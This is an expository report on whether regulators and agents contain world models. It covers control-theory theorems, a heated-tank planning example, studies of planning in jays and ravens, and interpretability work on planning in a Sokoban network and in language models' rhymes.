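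The proof supports a weaker claim than the title because, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge, it covers only the simplest optimal regulators. If the tank had two identical heaters and the regulator chose between them at random, the temperature would be just as steady, but the valve's position would no longer determine the regulator's action.

The mapping can also be constant. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that a regulator which does the same thing in every situation would count as a model of its system. For instance, if a tank's lid should stay closed in all weather, the simplest optimal regulator keeps it closed, and its behaviour contains no information about the weather.

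The theorem also does not involve any forecast. It treats the regulator's response as depending on what the system is doing, but does not specify how the regulator gets that information. It therefore covers both regulators that respond to an error and those that respond to its cause. Conant and Ashby illustrate the difference with a cow exposed to a stream of ice-cold air. The temperature in its brain rises without first falling, because the skin senses the cold before the blood cools. An animal that could respond only to cooler blood would start later, but the theorem would still apply to it.

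### A copy of the disturbance

The internal model principle in control theory is a more exact version of the idea. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved its best-known form, for linear systems, in the mid-1970s. Roughly, a system that removes all lasting error caused by a class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate those disturbances.

The tank's heater with integral control is a simple case. Let I be the stored sum of past errors, so that

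dI/dt = x

u = −0.9x − 0.25I

When the error x is zero, the memory I stops changing, so dI/dt = 0. It can then hold any constant value and so produce any constant signal. A steady cold stream d doesn't change either, so dd/dt = 0. The memory is a model of the stream in the sense that, with no error, it follows the same equation over time.

This copy fails against a disturbance that follows a different law. If the stream alternately warms and cools the tank by up to 1 degree per minute, in a regular 20-minute cycle, the same heater leaves the temperature swinging by about 0.90 degrees either way for as long as the stream lasts. Under proportional control alone, the swing would be 0.95 degrees. To remove it, the heater needs a part that would keep oscillating every 20 minutes even when the error is zero. Errors during the early cycles would set the size and timing of this oscillation. The heater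 would then add heat in step with each new chill, before the chill had changed the temperature. Like the controller that has recorded a fall in temperature at noon every day, it can anticipate only a disturbance that repeats on the same schedule.

Eduardo Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* describes the internal model principle as a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own conditions. Conditions are needed because a system can stay at its target without a model. For example, a tank that isn't connected to a pipe stays at its target level whatever flows through the pipe, yet contains no model of the flow. Francis and Wonham exclude such cases by requiring robustness, which means the controller must still remove the error when the properties of the system it controls change.

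Sontag instead requires signal detection, meaning that a sudden change in the disturbance must show in the output or one of its rates of change. The tank meets this condition because d appears directly in the equation for dx/dt. The disturbance must also keep returning close to its earlier values, as constant and rhythmic signals do. Two further technical conditions matter only for nonlinear systems.

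The core of Sontag's proof is easy to follow in the tank. If the error stays at zero forever, everything that acts on the water must cancel, so

0 = −0.25I + d

The memory must then be producing the exact opposite of the disturbance. It must be generating this signal itself, because it can't copy the disturbance from an error that is zero.

Sontag's example comes from chemotaxis, the way bacteria steer by chemicals in the water. When the concentration of a chemical around *Escherichia coli* changes, the activity of the enzymes that control its motors changes too, then returns to its usual level even if the concentration does not. An engineer designing a cruise control would prefer the car's speed not to change at all when the road gets steeper, but the bacterium has to respond to the change in concentration before its enzyme activity returns to normal.

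In a model by Pablo Iglesias and Andre Levchenko, the cell has bound and unbound receptors. Binding turns one kind into the other, so it doesn't change their total. The total's rate of change equals the gap between the receptors' activity and its usual level, so the total is a running sum of past errors, like I in the tank. Sontag points out that nobody needs the theorem once these equations are known. It would help biologists choose between rival models of a cell whose equations they don't know.

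Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, list four assumptions behind a more abstract version of the principle:

- The disturbance comes from an environment that neither the controller nor the system it controls can influence.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller's state changes without depending on the system it controls.
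- Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole.

Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong and the fourth hard to motivate. A heater violates the third if it has to keep water within half a degree of its target while draughts come and go, because it must keep reacting to the water's temperature. The fourth holds for the tank with a steady stream, where each value of d goes with one value of I.

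Even when all four assumptions hold, the "model" is only a mapping from the states of the environment to those of the controller. Baltieri and colleagues stress that this mapping exists in a designer's description of the two systems and need not be a mechanism inside the controller.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every good regulator, including needlessly complex ones. It does so by changing the definition of having a model, so that a regulator has one if an observer can consistently attribute beliefs about its environment to it.

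In a simplified example, the temperature of a water tank changes by 1 degree each minute, rising if the heater is on high and falling if it is on low. After each change, the heater measures the temperature relative to its target. It switches to low at +1, switches to high at −1, and keeps its current setting at 0. The observer wants the water to stay within 1 degree of the target.

The definition of a good regulator uses a *regulating set*, which is a non-empty set of joint states of the regulator and its environment. The observer counts every state in the set as good, and a system that is in the set never leaves it. The four states in the tank's regulating set are high heat with the water at −1 or 0, and low heat with the water at 0 or +1. The *belief map* assigns to each regulator state the environment states paired with it in the set. A heater on high "believes" that the water is at −1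 or 0, and a heater on low "believes" that it is at 0 or +1.

These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the heater was on high and the water was at −1 or 0 would expect 0 or +1 a minute later, and would be certain of +1 after a reading of +1. The belief attributed to the heater, which has now switched to low, is 0 or +1. This is vaguer but still true, and Virgo and colleagues accept it because they allow a regulator to forget. They prove in general that a collection of joint states is a regulating set exactly when the beliefs it defines update consistently, always imply that the goal is met, and are free of contradiction in at least one state of the regulator.

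Consistency is a weak test, however, because it depends only on the actions the regulator takes. This heater is never on low when the water is at −1. An observer could therefore attribute to it a model in which low heat at −1 makes the tank boil, and every belief would still update correctly.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. Because a doorstop has only one state, an observer always attributes the same belief to it, that the world is in a state in which the door stays open and will be in such a state at the next moment. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses, and whose attributed beliefs would change with each discovery. Many systems fall between the two.

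Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model. They also emphasise that the observer chooses where the regulator ends, what its goal is and how to interpret its success. A doorstop has a model in this sense, so the theorem doesn't even distinguish passive stability from feedback.

### The dispute over the Watt governor

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the Watt governor, whose spinning arms rise and close the steam valve as the engine speeds up. Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor controls the engine's speed without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed and adjust the valve. The governor has no such steps. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts van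 Gelder's view that representation, computation and step-by-step operation depend on one another.

Van Gelder also rejected the obvious candidate for a representation, the angle of the arms. The angle varies with the engine's speed, but he thought correlation was not enough for representation. Strictly, the two aren't even correlated, because the arms take time to respond. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that something can still be a representation when its relationship to what it represents changes.

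Bechtel is right that a delayed signal can still represent something, as a late weather report does. The valve also depends on the arms to follow the engine, so it is reasonable to say that their angle represents its speed. But the angle follows only the engine's recent speed, and no part of the governor corresponds to the speed the engine would reach if the valve stayed open.

Other researchers use the free energy principle to describe the governor as making predictions. The principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is that systems which persist behave as though they were reducing surprise about their sensory input. In these terms, the governor "predicts" the speed its maker set and closes the valve when the engine exceeds that prediction. Describing the governor this way doesn't change when it responds, because its arms still move only after the speed changes.

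Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that an observer can describe the governor as performing inference, but distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. The governor is a model of its environment only from an outside observer's perspective. A brain that generates predictions of its sensory input and corrects them has a model, which may matter for imagination and counterfactual thinking. Seth and colleagues regard the distinction as a matter of degree, and suggest that the claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. That claim is hard to justify for the governor, because its equations of motion already predict everything it does.

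The terms are ambiguous. Virgo and colleagues use "having a model" for the beliefs that an observer attributes to a regulator, but concede that if having a model is distinguished from being one, their regulators might only count as being models.

### Grading systems by how far their models reach

If almost any persisting system can count as reducing surprise, the free energy principle needs a further criterion to distinguish a planner from a cup of tea. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) proposes the "temporal depth" of a system's generative model, which is how far into the past and future the system can make inferences with the model. A generative model assigns probabilities to observations given their hidden causes.

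The quantity that such a system reduces is its free energy,

F = −log P(o) + D

Here P(o) is the probability that the model assigns to an observation o, so the first term, the surprise, is large when the observation is improbable. D measures how far the system's beliefs about hidden causes are from the beliefs it should hold after seeing o. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise.

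A cup of tea cools at a rate that depends only on its present temperature and its surroundings. Beni and Friston call this a simple form of goal-directedness and say that negative feedback can describe it, in the broad sense that also applies to a draining bathtub. On their account, evolution also has no depth, because selection acts on the organisms that exist now, without a model of what would happen if selection were different.

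Unlike the tea itself, a person who adds cold milk to hot tea has beliefs about how it would taste with and without the milk, and about what she would learn from a careful sip. Beni and Friston say that she reduces *expected* free energy, which is the expected cost of an action minus the information she expects to gain from it. A sip might scald her tongue, but she would also learn how hot the tea is. They compare the step from tea to tea drinker with the step from homeostasis to allostasis.

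The emphasis on the consequences of alternative actions is useful, but "temporal depth" is a poor name for it, because how far ahead a system's response reaches is separate from whether the system compares alternatives. Cyanobacteria that respond to short days prepare for cold that may be weeks away without comparing any alternatives. A scale based only on how far ahead a response reaches would rank them above the tea drinker, who considers several actions but may look only a few seconds ahead.

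Beni and Friston also associate anticipatory behaviour in animals with models of this kind, but the bacteria that prepare for maltose when they encounter lactose show that anticipation doesn't require such models. Beni and Friston describe temporal depth as an operational measure, but they classify the tea, evolution and the tea drinker by argument, without calculating a depth for any of them.

### A model recovered from choices

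Richens and colleagues start from a much stronger requirement than good regulation. Their agent must do well at many different goals, including ones that take many steps. They prove that an observer can work out from such an agent's choices how its environment responds to its actions.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent has at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P, and some sequence of actions can take the environment from any state to any other. A *world model* is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limit on its error.

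A basic goal is to reach certain states, either at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence that the agent has to complete in order, and the agent may also have a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but its performance must satisfy a *regret bound*:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

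With δ = 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent for every goal up to depth n.

The method for recovering the model works like a series of bets. Suppose that turning the heater up in a certain state brings the water to its target with probability 0.7, and an investigator wants to find this number. The investigator gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Both require the agent to return to that state ten times and turn the heater up each time. One way succeeds if the water reaches its target at most r times, and the other if it does so more than r times. The two ways start with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it has chosen.

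The better bet is "more than six" if r is 6, with a 65% chance, and "at most seven" if r is 7, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore changes its bet between 6 and 7, and the investigator can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. An agent with δ = 0.2 would have to make the same two choices, because in each case the worse bet has less than 80% of the better one's chance. The investigator could infer only a wider range from this agent's choices, though, because the agent might have chosen the worse bet if the two chances had been closer.

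Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, this limit is 0.24 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 101. Deep enough goals make the limit as small as we like, even for an agent that often fails.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no other formula would give one either, because the choices of even a perfect "myopic" agent, whose goals concern only the next state, need not reveal anything about the size of any probability. Such an agent can identify the action most likely to work without estimating how likely it is. It would make the same choice whether high and low heat had success rates of 70% and 10% or of 90% and 30%.

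They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the regret bound. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any training method that produces an agent able to handle a wide range of long tasks also gives it a world model. They hope people can extract such models from AI systems to check whether the systems' plans are safe. Their conclusion does not establish whether a trained network uses its model to plan.

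The theorem supports a weaker conclusion about threats, because many of them are rare. If P is 0.001, the error limit at depth 101 with δ = 0.2 is 0.005, five times P, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible harm such as the agent's own destruction. Death is a state an animal can't leave, so the theorem doesn't cover animals that can die, although Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death could explain why animals had to succeed without repeated attempts, and so had to learn a world model.

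### Chance and partial observation

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees its whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts partly at random can avoid learning some of what a deterministic agent must learn, so the recovered estimate is less accurate, and the proof works only if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent can reach at least half the best possible chance of winning without knowing anything about the heater. Exactly one of the two bets on the heater must come true, so an agent that tosses a coin between them wins half the time, and even the better bet's chance of winning is at most one.

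Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.3, and the agent must choose between one success and a run of failures as its goal. Three failures in a row have a 34% chance, so a perfect agent chooses them over one success. Four in a row have a 24% chance, so it chooses the single success. From these two choices alone, an observer can infer that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

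The result for partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out. Since the agent also has unlimited time, after its first action it can do no better than move at random until it has completed enough trials. Its only informed decision is which bet to take at the start, and for this it has to know the odds.

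Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. If the goals referred to observations instead of states, an agent that saw all states as identical could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A real system facing a threat has limited time and must rely on what it observes, so this extension gives little reason to think that such a system must contain a world model.

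### Three senses of "model"

These theorems use "model" in three main senses. It can mean a mapping between the states of a regulator and those of its environment, a copy of the law that governs how a disturbance changes, or a predictor of the results of actions the system hasn't tried.

| Sense of "model" | Examples | What it provides | Gives the results of untried actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Table of valve positions and heater settings, governor's arms, doorstop's constant "belief" | Which state or response goes with which situation | No |
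| Copy of the disturbance's law | Integral term, oscillator with a 20-minute cycle, receptor total in *E. coli* | How the disturbance will continue if its law doesn't change | No |
| Predictor of untried actions | World model recovered by Richens and colleagues | What each action would lead to from each state | Yes |

A system can plan only if it can predict the effects of actions that haven't been tried. Suppose cold water is on its way to the tank when the heater breaks. A second valve could let in hot water, but nobody has ever opened it. The table that pairs valve positions with heater settings has no entry for the hot water. The integral term can project the cold stream's effect forward at a steady 1 degree per minute, but it can't predict what opening the second valve would do.

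The tank's equation does provide this information. If the fully open valve adds 2 degrees per minute, then u is 0 with the valve shut, 1 with it half open and 2 with it fully open. The water would settle 10 degrees too cold, at its target or 10 degrees too warm, respectively. A system that can calculate these three results can choose the half-open position before the cold arrives, without having tried any of the positions.

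A regulator can act in advance without a full model of the system it regulates. A heater wired to a valve sensor needs only a rule linking the sensor's warning to a response, and an oscillator that has locked onto a rhythm needs only a copy of the rule that the disturbance follows. Either can act before the temperature changes, so a regulator's early response is not evidence that it contains a predictor.

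An agent can also contain a predictor without using it. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent compares consequences when it acts. An agent that only looked up the right action for every goal and history in an enormous table would satisfy their theorem, and an investigator could recover the probabilities from the table. Such a table soon becomes impractical because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A compact agent that handles deep goals therefore probably works out its actions in some other way, but the theorem doesn't establish how.

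## Model-based planning

In model-based planning, an agent chooses by comparing the consequences that its predictive model gives for several candidate actions.

### The planning loop

A planner repeats six steps:

1. Estimate the present state from the available measurements.
2. Propose several courses of action.
3. Predict what each would lead to, as far ahead as the horizon.
4. Score the predicted results.
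5. Carry out the first action of the best plan.
6. Observe what happens, then plan again.

Model predictive control is an engineering method that works this way. At each step, a computer looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ ℓ(xⱼ, uⱼ) + V(final x)

The sum runs over the steps j between now and the horizon. Each term ℓ is the penalty for one step, such as the fuel used or the distance from a target, and V is an optional penalty for the plan's final state. The method can also reject any plan that breaks a fixed limit. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives temperature limits as an example, and explains that repeating the calculation after every action adds feedback to a plan that would otherwise be carried out blindly.

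A planner may have to calculate the current state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to predict the new state from the old one and the last action, then correct the prediction with a new measurement. For example, if a model predicts that a tank is 1 degree too warm and a thermometer shows 1.4 degrees too warm, the best estimate is their average, 1.2, provided the two are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated.

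As *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) points out, the controller needs a model of how the state changes under each candidate action and a forecast of any outside influences that matter. These requirements are separate. For example, the heated tank's equation gives the effect of extra heat but not when cold will arrive.

### Preheating the tank

Suppose the tank stands near an open hatch and its heater is weak, so u can only be between −0.5 and 0.5. When the wind blows, a draught cools the water by 1 degree per minute (d = −1). The water must never be more than 2 degrees below its target (x ≥ −2). A weather forecast gives the start and length of each draught well in advance. The planner can also shut the hatch, which keeps the draught out but stops the ventilation, so it does this only if heating alone cannot keep the water within the limit.

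With the heater fully on during the draught, the tank obeys

dx/dt = −0.1x − 0.5

If x₀ is the deviation when the draught starts, then t minutes later

x = −5 + (x₀ + 5)e^(−0.1t)

A tank that starts at its target falls to −3.2 by the end of a 10-minute draught. Feedback cannot prevent this, because the heater is already giving all it can from the first moment. The only remedy is to start with warmer water. To end a draught of T minutes at exactly −2, the tank has to start at

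x₀ = 3e^(0.1T) − 5

For a 10-minute draught, the water must start 3.2 degrees above the target. With the heater fully on, s minutes of preheating warm the water to x = 5(1 − e^(−0.1s)) degrees above the target, so it reaches 3.2 degrees after about 10 minutes. The planner therefore turns the heater fully on 10 minutes before the draught arrives. A thermostat would instead turn the heat down as soon as the water rose above the target.

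For a 5-minute draught, the formula gives a starting point slightly below zero, so the tank needs no preheating. For a 15-minute draught, the tank would have to start 8.4 degrees too warm. The heater can raise it by at most 5 degrees, so the planner has to shut the hatch. Preheating can handle draughts of up to about 12 minutes.

The table gives the lowest value of x that the model predicts for four plans.

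| Plan | 5-minute draught | 10-minute draught | 15-minute draught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heater at its ordinary setting | −3.93 | −6.32 | −7.77 |
| Heat fully from the start of the draught | −1.97 | −3.16 | −3.88 |
| Heat fully from 10 minutes before | −0.05 | −2.00 | −3.18 |
| Shut the hatch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feedforward rule could store any one of these answers. "Start heating 10 minutes before the wind" is right for a 10-minute draught, wasteful for a 5-minute one and inadequate for a 15-minute one. A longer list of rules could cover all three, but someone would have to work out each entry, and the entries would go out of date if the equipment changed. If the heater lost a fifth of its power, the temperature would have to start 4.9 degrees above the target to withstand a 10-minute draught, but the heater could raise it to only 4 degrees above. The planner would need only the heater's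 new power in its equation to calculate that it must now shut the hatch.

Planning again at every step allows the plan to change with the forecast. *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (2018) describes a controller that receives a new series of predicted disturbances at each step, which need not match the previous series. If the forecast drops from 10 minutes of wind to 5 when the tank has been preheating for 5 minutes, the planner stops heating and the water starts to drift back toward its target. If the forecast rises to 15 minutes instead, the planner shuts the hatch.

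The preheating also depends on lead time. If the first sign of a 10-minute draught appears only 5 minutes before it starts, full heating raises the water temperature by 2 degrees, and the tank breaks the rule 8.4 minutes into the draught. The planner would have to shut the hatch, even though its model and heater are the same as before.

### Skinnerian and Popperian creatures

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar distinction between animals. A *Skinnerian* creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries various actions and repeats those that bring a reward. A *Popperian* creature tests possible actions in an inner model of the world and rejects the bad ones before it moves. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that foresight lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

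A Skinnerian heater could also learn to preheat the tank. It might try preheating for 2 minutes, then 6, then 10, and keep the setting that worked, but the water would get too cold on each failed attempt. A Popperian heater would calculate the result of each setting before acting, so those failures would happen only in the calculation. Dennett pointed out that learning by trial works well as long as an early mistake doesn't kill the learner.

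A Popperian creature's choices depend on the accuracy of its inner model. If the model is wrong, the creature may reject the one action that would have saved it, which a Skinnerian creature might have tried by luck. After training, the two may behave identically, because a habit and a fresh calculation can both lead to the same preheating. Dennett thought that mammals, birds and perhaps even fish sort through their options in advance to some extent, but experiments on two groups of birds show how hard this is to establish.

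### Scrub-jays that store food for the morning

Raby and colleagues (2007) tested whether western scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later, would store it where they would need it. Over six days, each bird spent some mornings in a compartment where it found breakfast and others in a second compartment where it had no food for two hours. On the sixth evening, the birds could hide food in both compartments for the first time (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021, *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*). They stored about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to the review *Time in mind*. There were eight birds, and a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 50 such experiments.

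In a second experiment, one compartment had always provided one kind of food and the other a different kind. The jays tended to store each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

The main strength of the design is that it rules out reward for earlier storing as an explanation for these results. Before the test, the birds had only powdered food, which they couldn't hide, so they had never stored anything in the compartments and recovered it.

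However, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays might simply prefer to store a food where they have not found it before. This habit would spread out their supplies and protect them from thieves. Amodio and colleagues mention some support from wild crows, which carried walnuts up to 2 kilometres from the tree before hiding them. A jay with this preference would store food in the compartment where it had not been given breakfast, even if it predicted nothing about the next morning.

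Amodio and colleagues designed a test for which the two explanations predict opposite results. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in a repeating three-day cycle, while the food alternated between two kinds. If the cycles start with compartment A and peanuts, then after nine days A has provided peanuts twice and macadamia nuts once, and the bird is due to find macadamia nuts there on day ten. A bird that plans should store peanuts in A to have both foods in the morning, whereas a bird that evens out supplies should store macadamia nuts, because A has provided fewer of them.

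Nine jays took part in this experiment, and eight in a version that compared food with no food. Neither explanation fitted the results, which were most consistent with the birds spreading their food evenly over the three compartments. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, since the species was different and a planner would have had to keep track of two overlapping cycles. But it gives no evidence of planning where planning and the simpler habit would lead to different behaviour.

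Other attempts have had mixed results. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that Canada jays did not store food for the morning as scrub-jays did, and that some related findings have failed to replicate. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* describes Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis's objection that scrub-jays had not shown a preference for storing food that they would want more later. That would be a stricter test than planning requires. The tank's planner, for example, predicts a temperature, but its scoring rule never changes.

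### Ravens that keep a tool

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested ravens, which do not use tools in the wild, with objects that became useful only later. Each bird first learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a bottle cap for food. It then had to choose between the useful object and three useless ones, 15 minutes or, in another version, 17 hours before it could use the object. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than the 25% expected by chance. They also tended to pass up a small immediate reward to take it.

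Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, replied with a computer simulation of a learner that makes no predictions about alternative actions. It stores two kinds of number: v is the value of doing something in a given situation, and w is the value of the situation itself. After an action leads to a new situation, both change:

change in v = α(u + w′ − v)

change in w = α(u + w′ − w)

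Here u is the inborn value of the new situation, such as the value of food, and w′ is its learned value. The learning rate α can differ between the two equations.

Suppose that food is worth 10 and α is 0.5. The first time a raven opens the box with the stone, the value of being at the box rises from 0 to 5. The next time the raven picks up the stone and reaches the box, the value of picking up the stone rises to 2.5, although doing so brings no food by itself. With more training, this value approaches 10. The raven will then choose the stone over useless objects and over a small piece of food worth less than the stone.

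The length of the delay doesn't appear in these equations, so the learner can choose the stone whether it has to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours. Lind's simulation reproduced the main patterns in the raven study and in an earlier one on orangutans and bonobos. The ravens had at least 35 training trials with the bottle cap and had also handled the useless objects without reward, so the simulated learner had ample experience to learn from.

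Lind concluded that associative learning can't be ruled out, which is weaker than saying that the ravens did not plan. In support, Lind cites programs that beat people at chess and Go as examples of what associative learning can do, but this argument fails because AlphaZero, the best known of them, also searches through possible future moves using the rules of the game. Its success shows what learned values and planning can do together. The raven results remain in dispute, as *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* notes.

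### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

Researchers can look for a plan inside an artificial network and change it. *Model-free* reinforcement learning trains a network through reward, much as a Skinnerian creature learns, without giving it an explicit predictive model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such a network had learned to plan anyway.

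The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. A good player has to anticipate such mistakes. The network runs three rounds of internal calculation before each move.

Bush and colleagues required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a particular kind of information in a network's activity. For each square of the grid, the probes could predict the direction from which the player would next enter it, or the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The same kind of probe did much worse when given only the picture of the puzzle, so the network had already computed much of this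 information.

Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets over successive rounds of calculation. In some examples, the network began a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates across 200 levels of each kind, alongside those for random patterns of similar strength.

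| Layer of the network | Player's route changed | Random patterns | Box's route changed | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These effects are strong, though the results for random patterns varied widely between trials. The probes showed that marking the short route as "never" at every step also changed the rest of the predicted route. This fits a revised plan better than it fits the intervention simply blocking the short route, which might work even if the network had no plan.

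The effect of extra time is further evidence against a stored table, which would give the same answer however much time it had. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, the network had 15 more rounds of calculation, and its predicted routes became more accurate. This extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the stage of training when the probes could reliably find its routes.

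This is good evidence of planning in one kind of network solving one kind of puzzle. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from individual examples. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The result goes beyond the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which doesn't show whether an agent uses its model to plan.

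### Rhymes and articles in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study which suggested that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare for later tokens while choosing earlier ones. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it started the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit", and the line it wrote led up to that word with a comparison. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model often ended the line with "habit" and worded the rest of it differently.

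Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for hidden planning of this kind. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce both that word and wording that prepares for it. They reject the common practice of counting a future word as planned whenever a probe can detect it. For example, a model that only counts upward in twos has predictable future outputs but doesn't need a plan to produce them.

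In their simplest test, a model must supply the word after "Someone who handles financial records is". "An" is correct if the model will continue with "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. The smallest two always chose "a". Switching off the internal features that represented the coming word made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them fivefold made it much more likely where the model had failed. Strengthening random features did not help in this way.

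The models did less well with couplets. Without interference, the best model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did, so the models had picked a rhyme early without preparing much for it.

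Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. In the larger models of three families, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer, but the effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line instead. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

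Maar and colleagues came to a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and could change the rhyme in all of them, usually about as often as the model rhymed without intervention. They call planning of this kind universal. But their intervention usually acted on the last word of the first line, so it may have changed the sound to be matched without affecting any plan.

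In another test that addresses this problem, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new ending. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have helped set up that rhyme. They also found that changing the planned answer to a question changed the choice between "a" and "an" in every model.

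These results may be compatible if most of the preparation covers only a few words. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that prepared for short phrases such as "in the night", even though the models rarely planned a whole line. Researchers have not yet settled which methods work. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that the original rhyme finding replicated in open models, but that methods acting directly on a model's main stream of activity failed. Maar and colleagues, however, used such a method successfully.

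Preparing for a chosen rhyme does not meet this report's definition of model-based planning, because none of these studies showed a model scoring several endings by their predicted consequences. The evidence from Sokoban comes closer to meeting it. The studies also don't cover planning that a model writes out before it answers, and all the open models they tested are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

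### What planning costs

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that networks learn planning late in training because it takes substantial resources to implement and simpler methods reduce their errors first. The tank's planner has several drawbacks too.

Model-based planning depends on the accuracy of its model and forecast. If the 10-minute draught cools the water by 1.2 degrees per minute instead of 1, the preheated tank falls to −3.3 degrees. Replanning can prevent this. The water cools faster than predicted from the first minute, so the system can detect the error early, and the water stays above −2 degrees for 7 minutes, which leaves time to shut the hatch. Zhu describes a similar problem in robotics, where behaviour that works in a simulator may fail in the real world because the two don't match.

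Sometimes no plan can meet the limits. *Advanced Discrete-Time Control Methods for Industrial Applications* (2015) warns that a large unexpected disturbance or a poor model can make fixed limits impossible to meet, and advises against making limits on the output absolute. If the hatch jams open before a 15-minute draught, every plan breaks the rule, and a program that accepts only plans within the rule has none to carry out. A planner that instead penalises each degree below −2 can preheat for as long as possible and keep the lowest temperature close to −2.8.

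The computation needed to check every plan grows quickly with the horizon. If the heater can only be fully on or at its ordinary setting in each minute, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) plans for the next 20 minutes. If the hatch can also be open or shut in each minute, there are about a trillion. Engineers can avoid checking every plan when the equations are as simple as the tank's, but many problems are harder.

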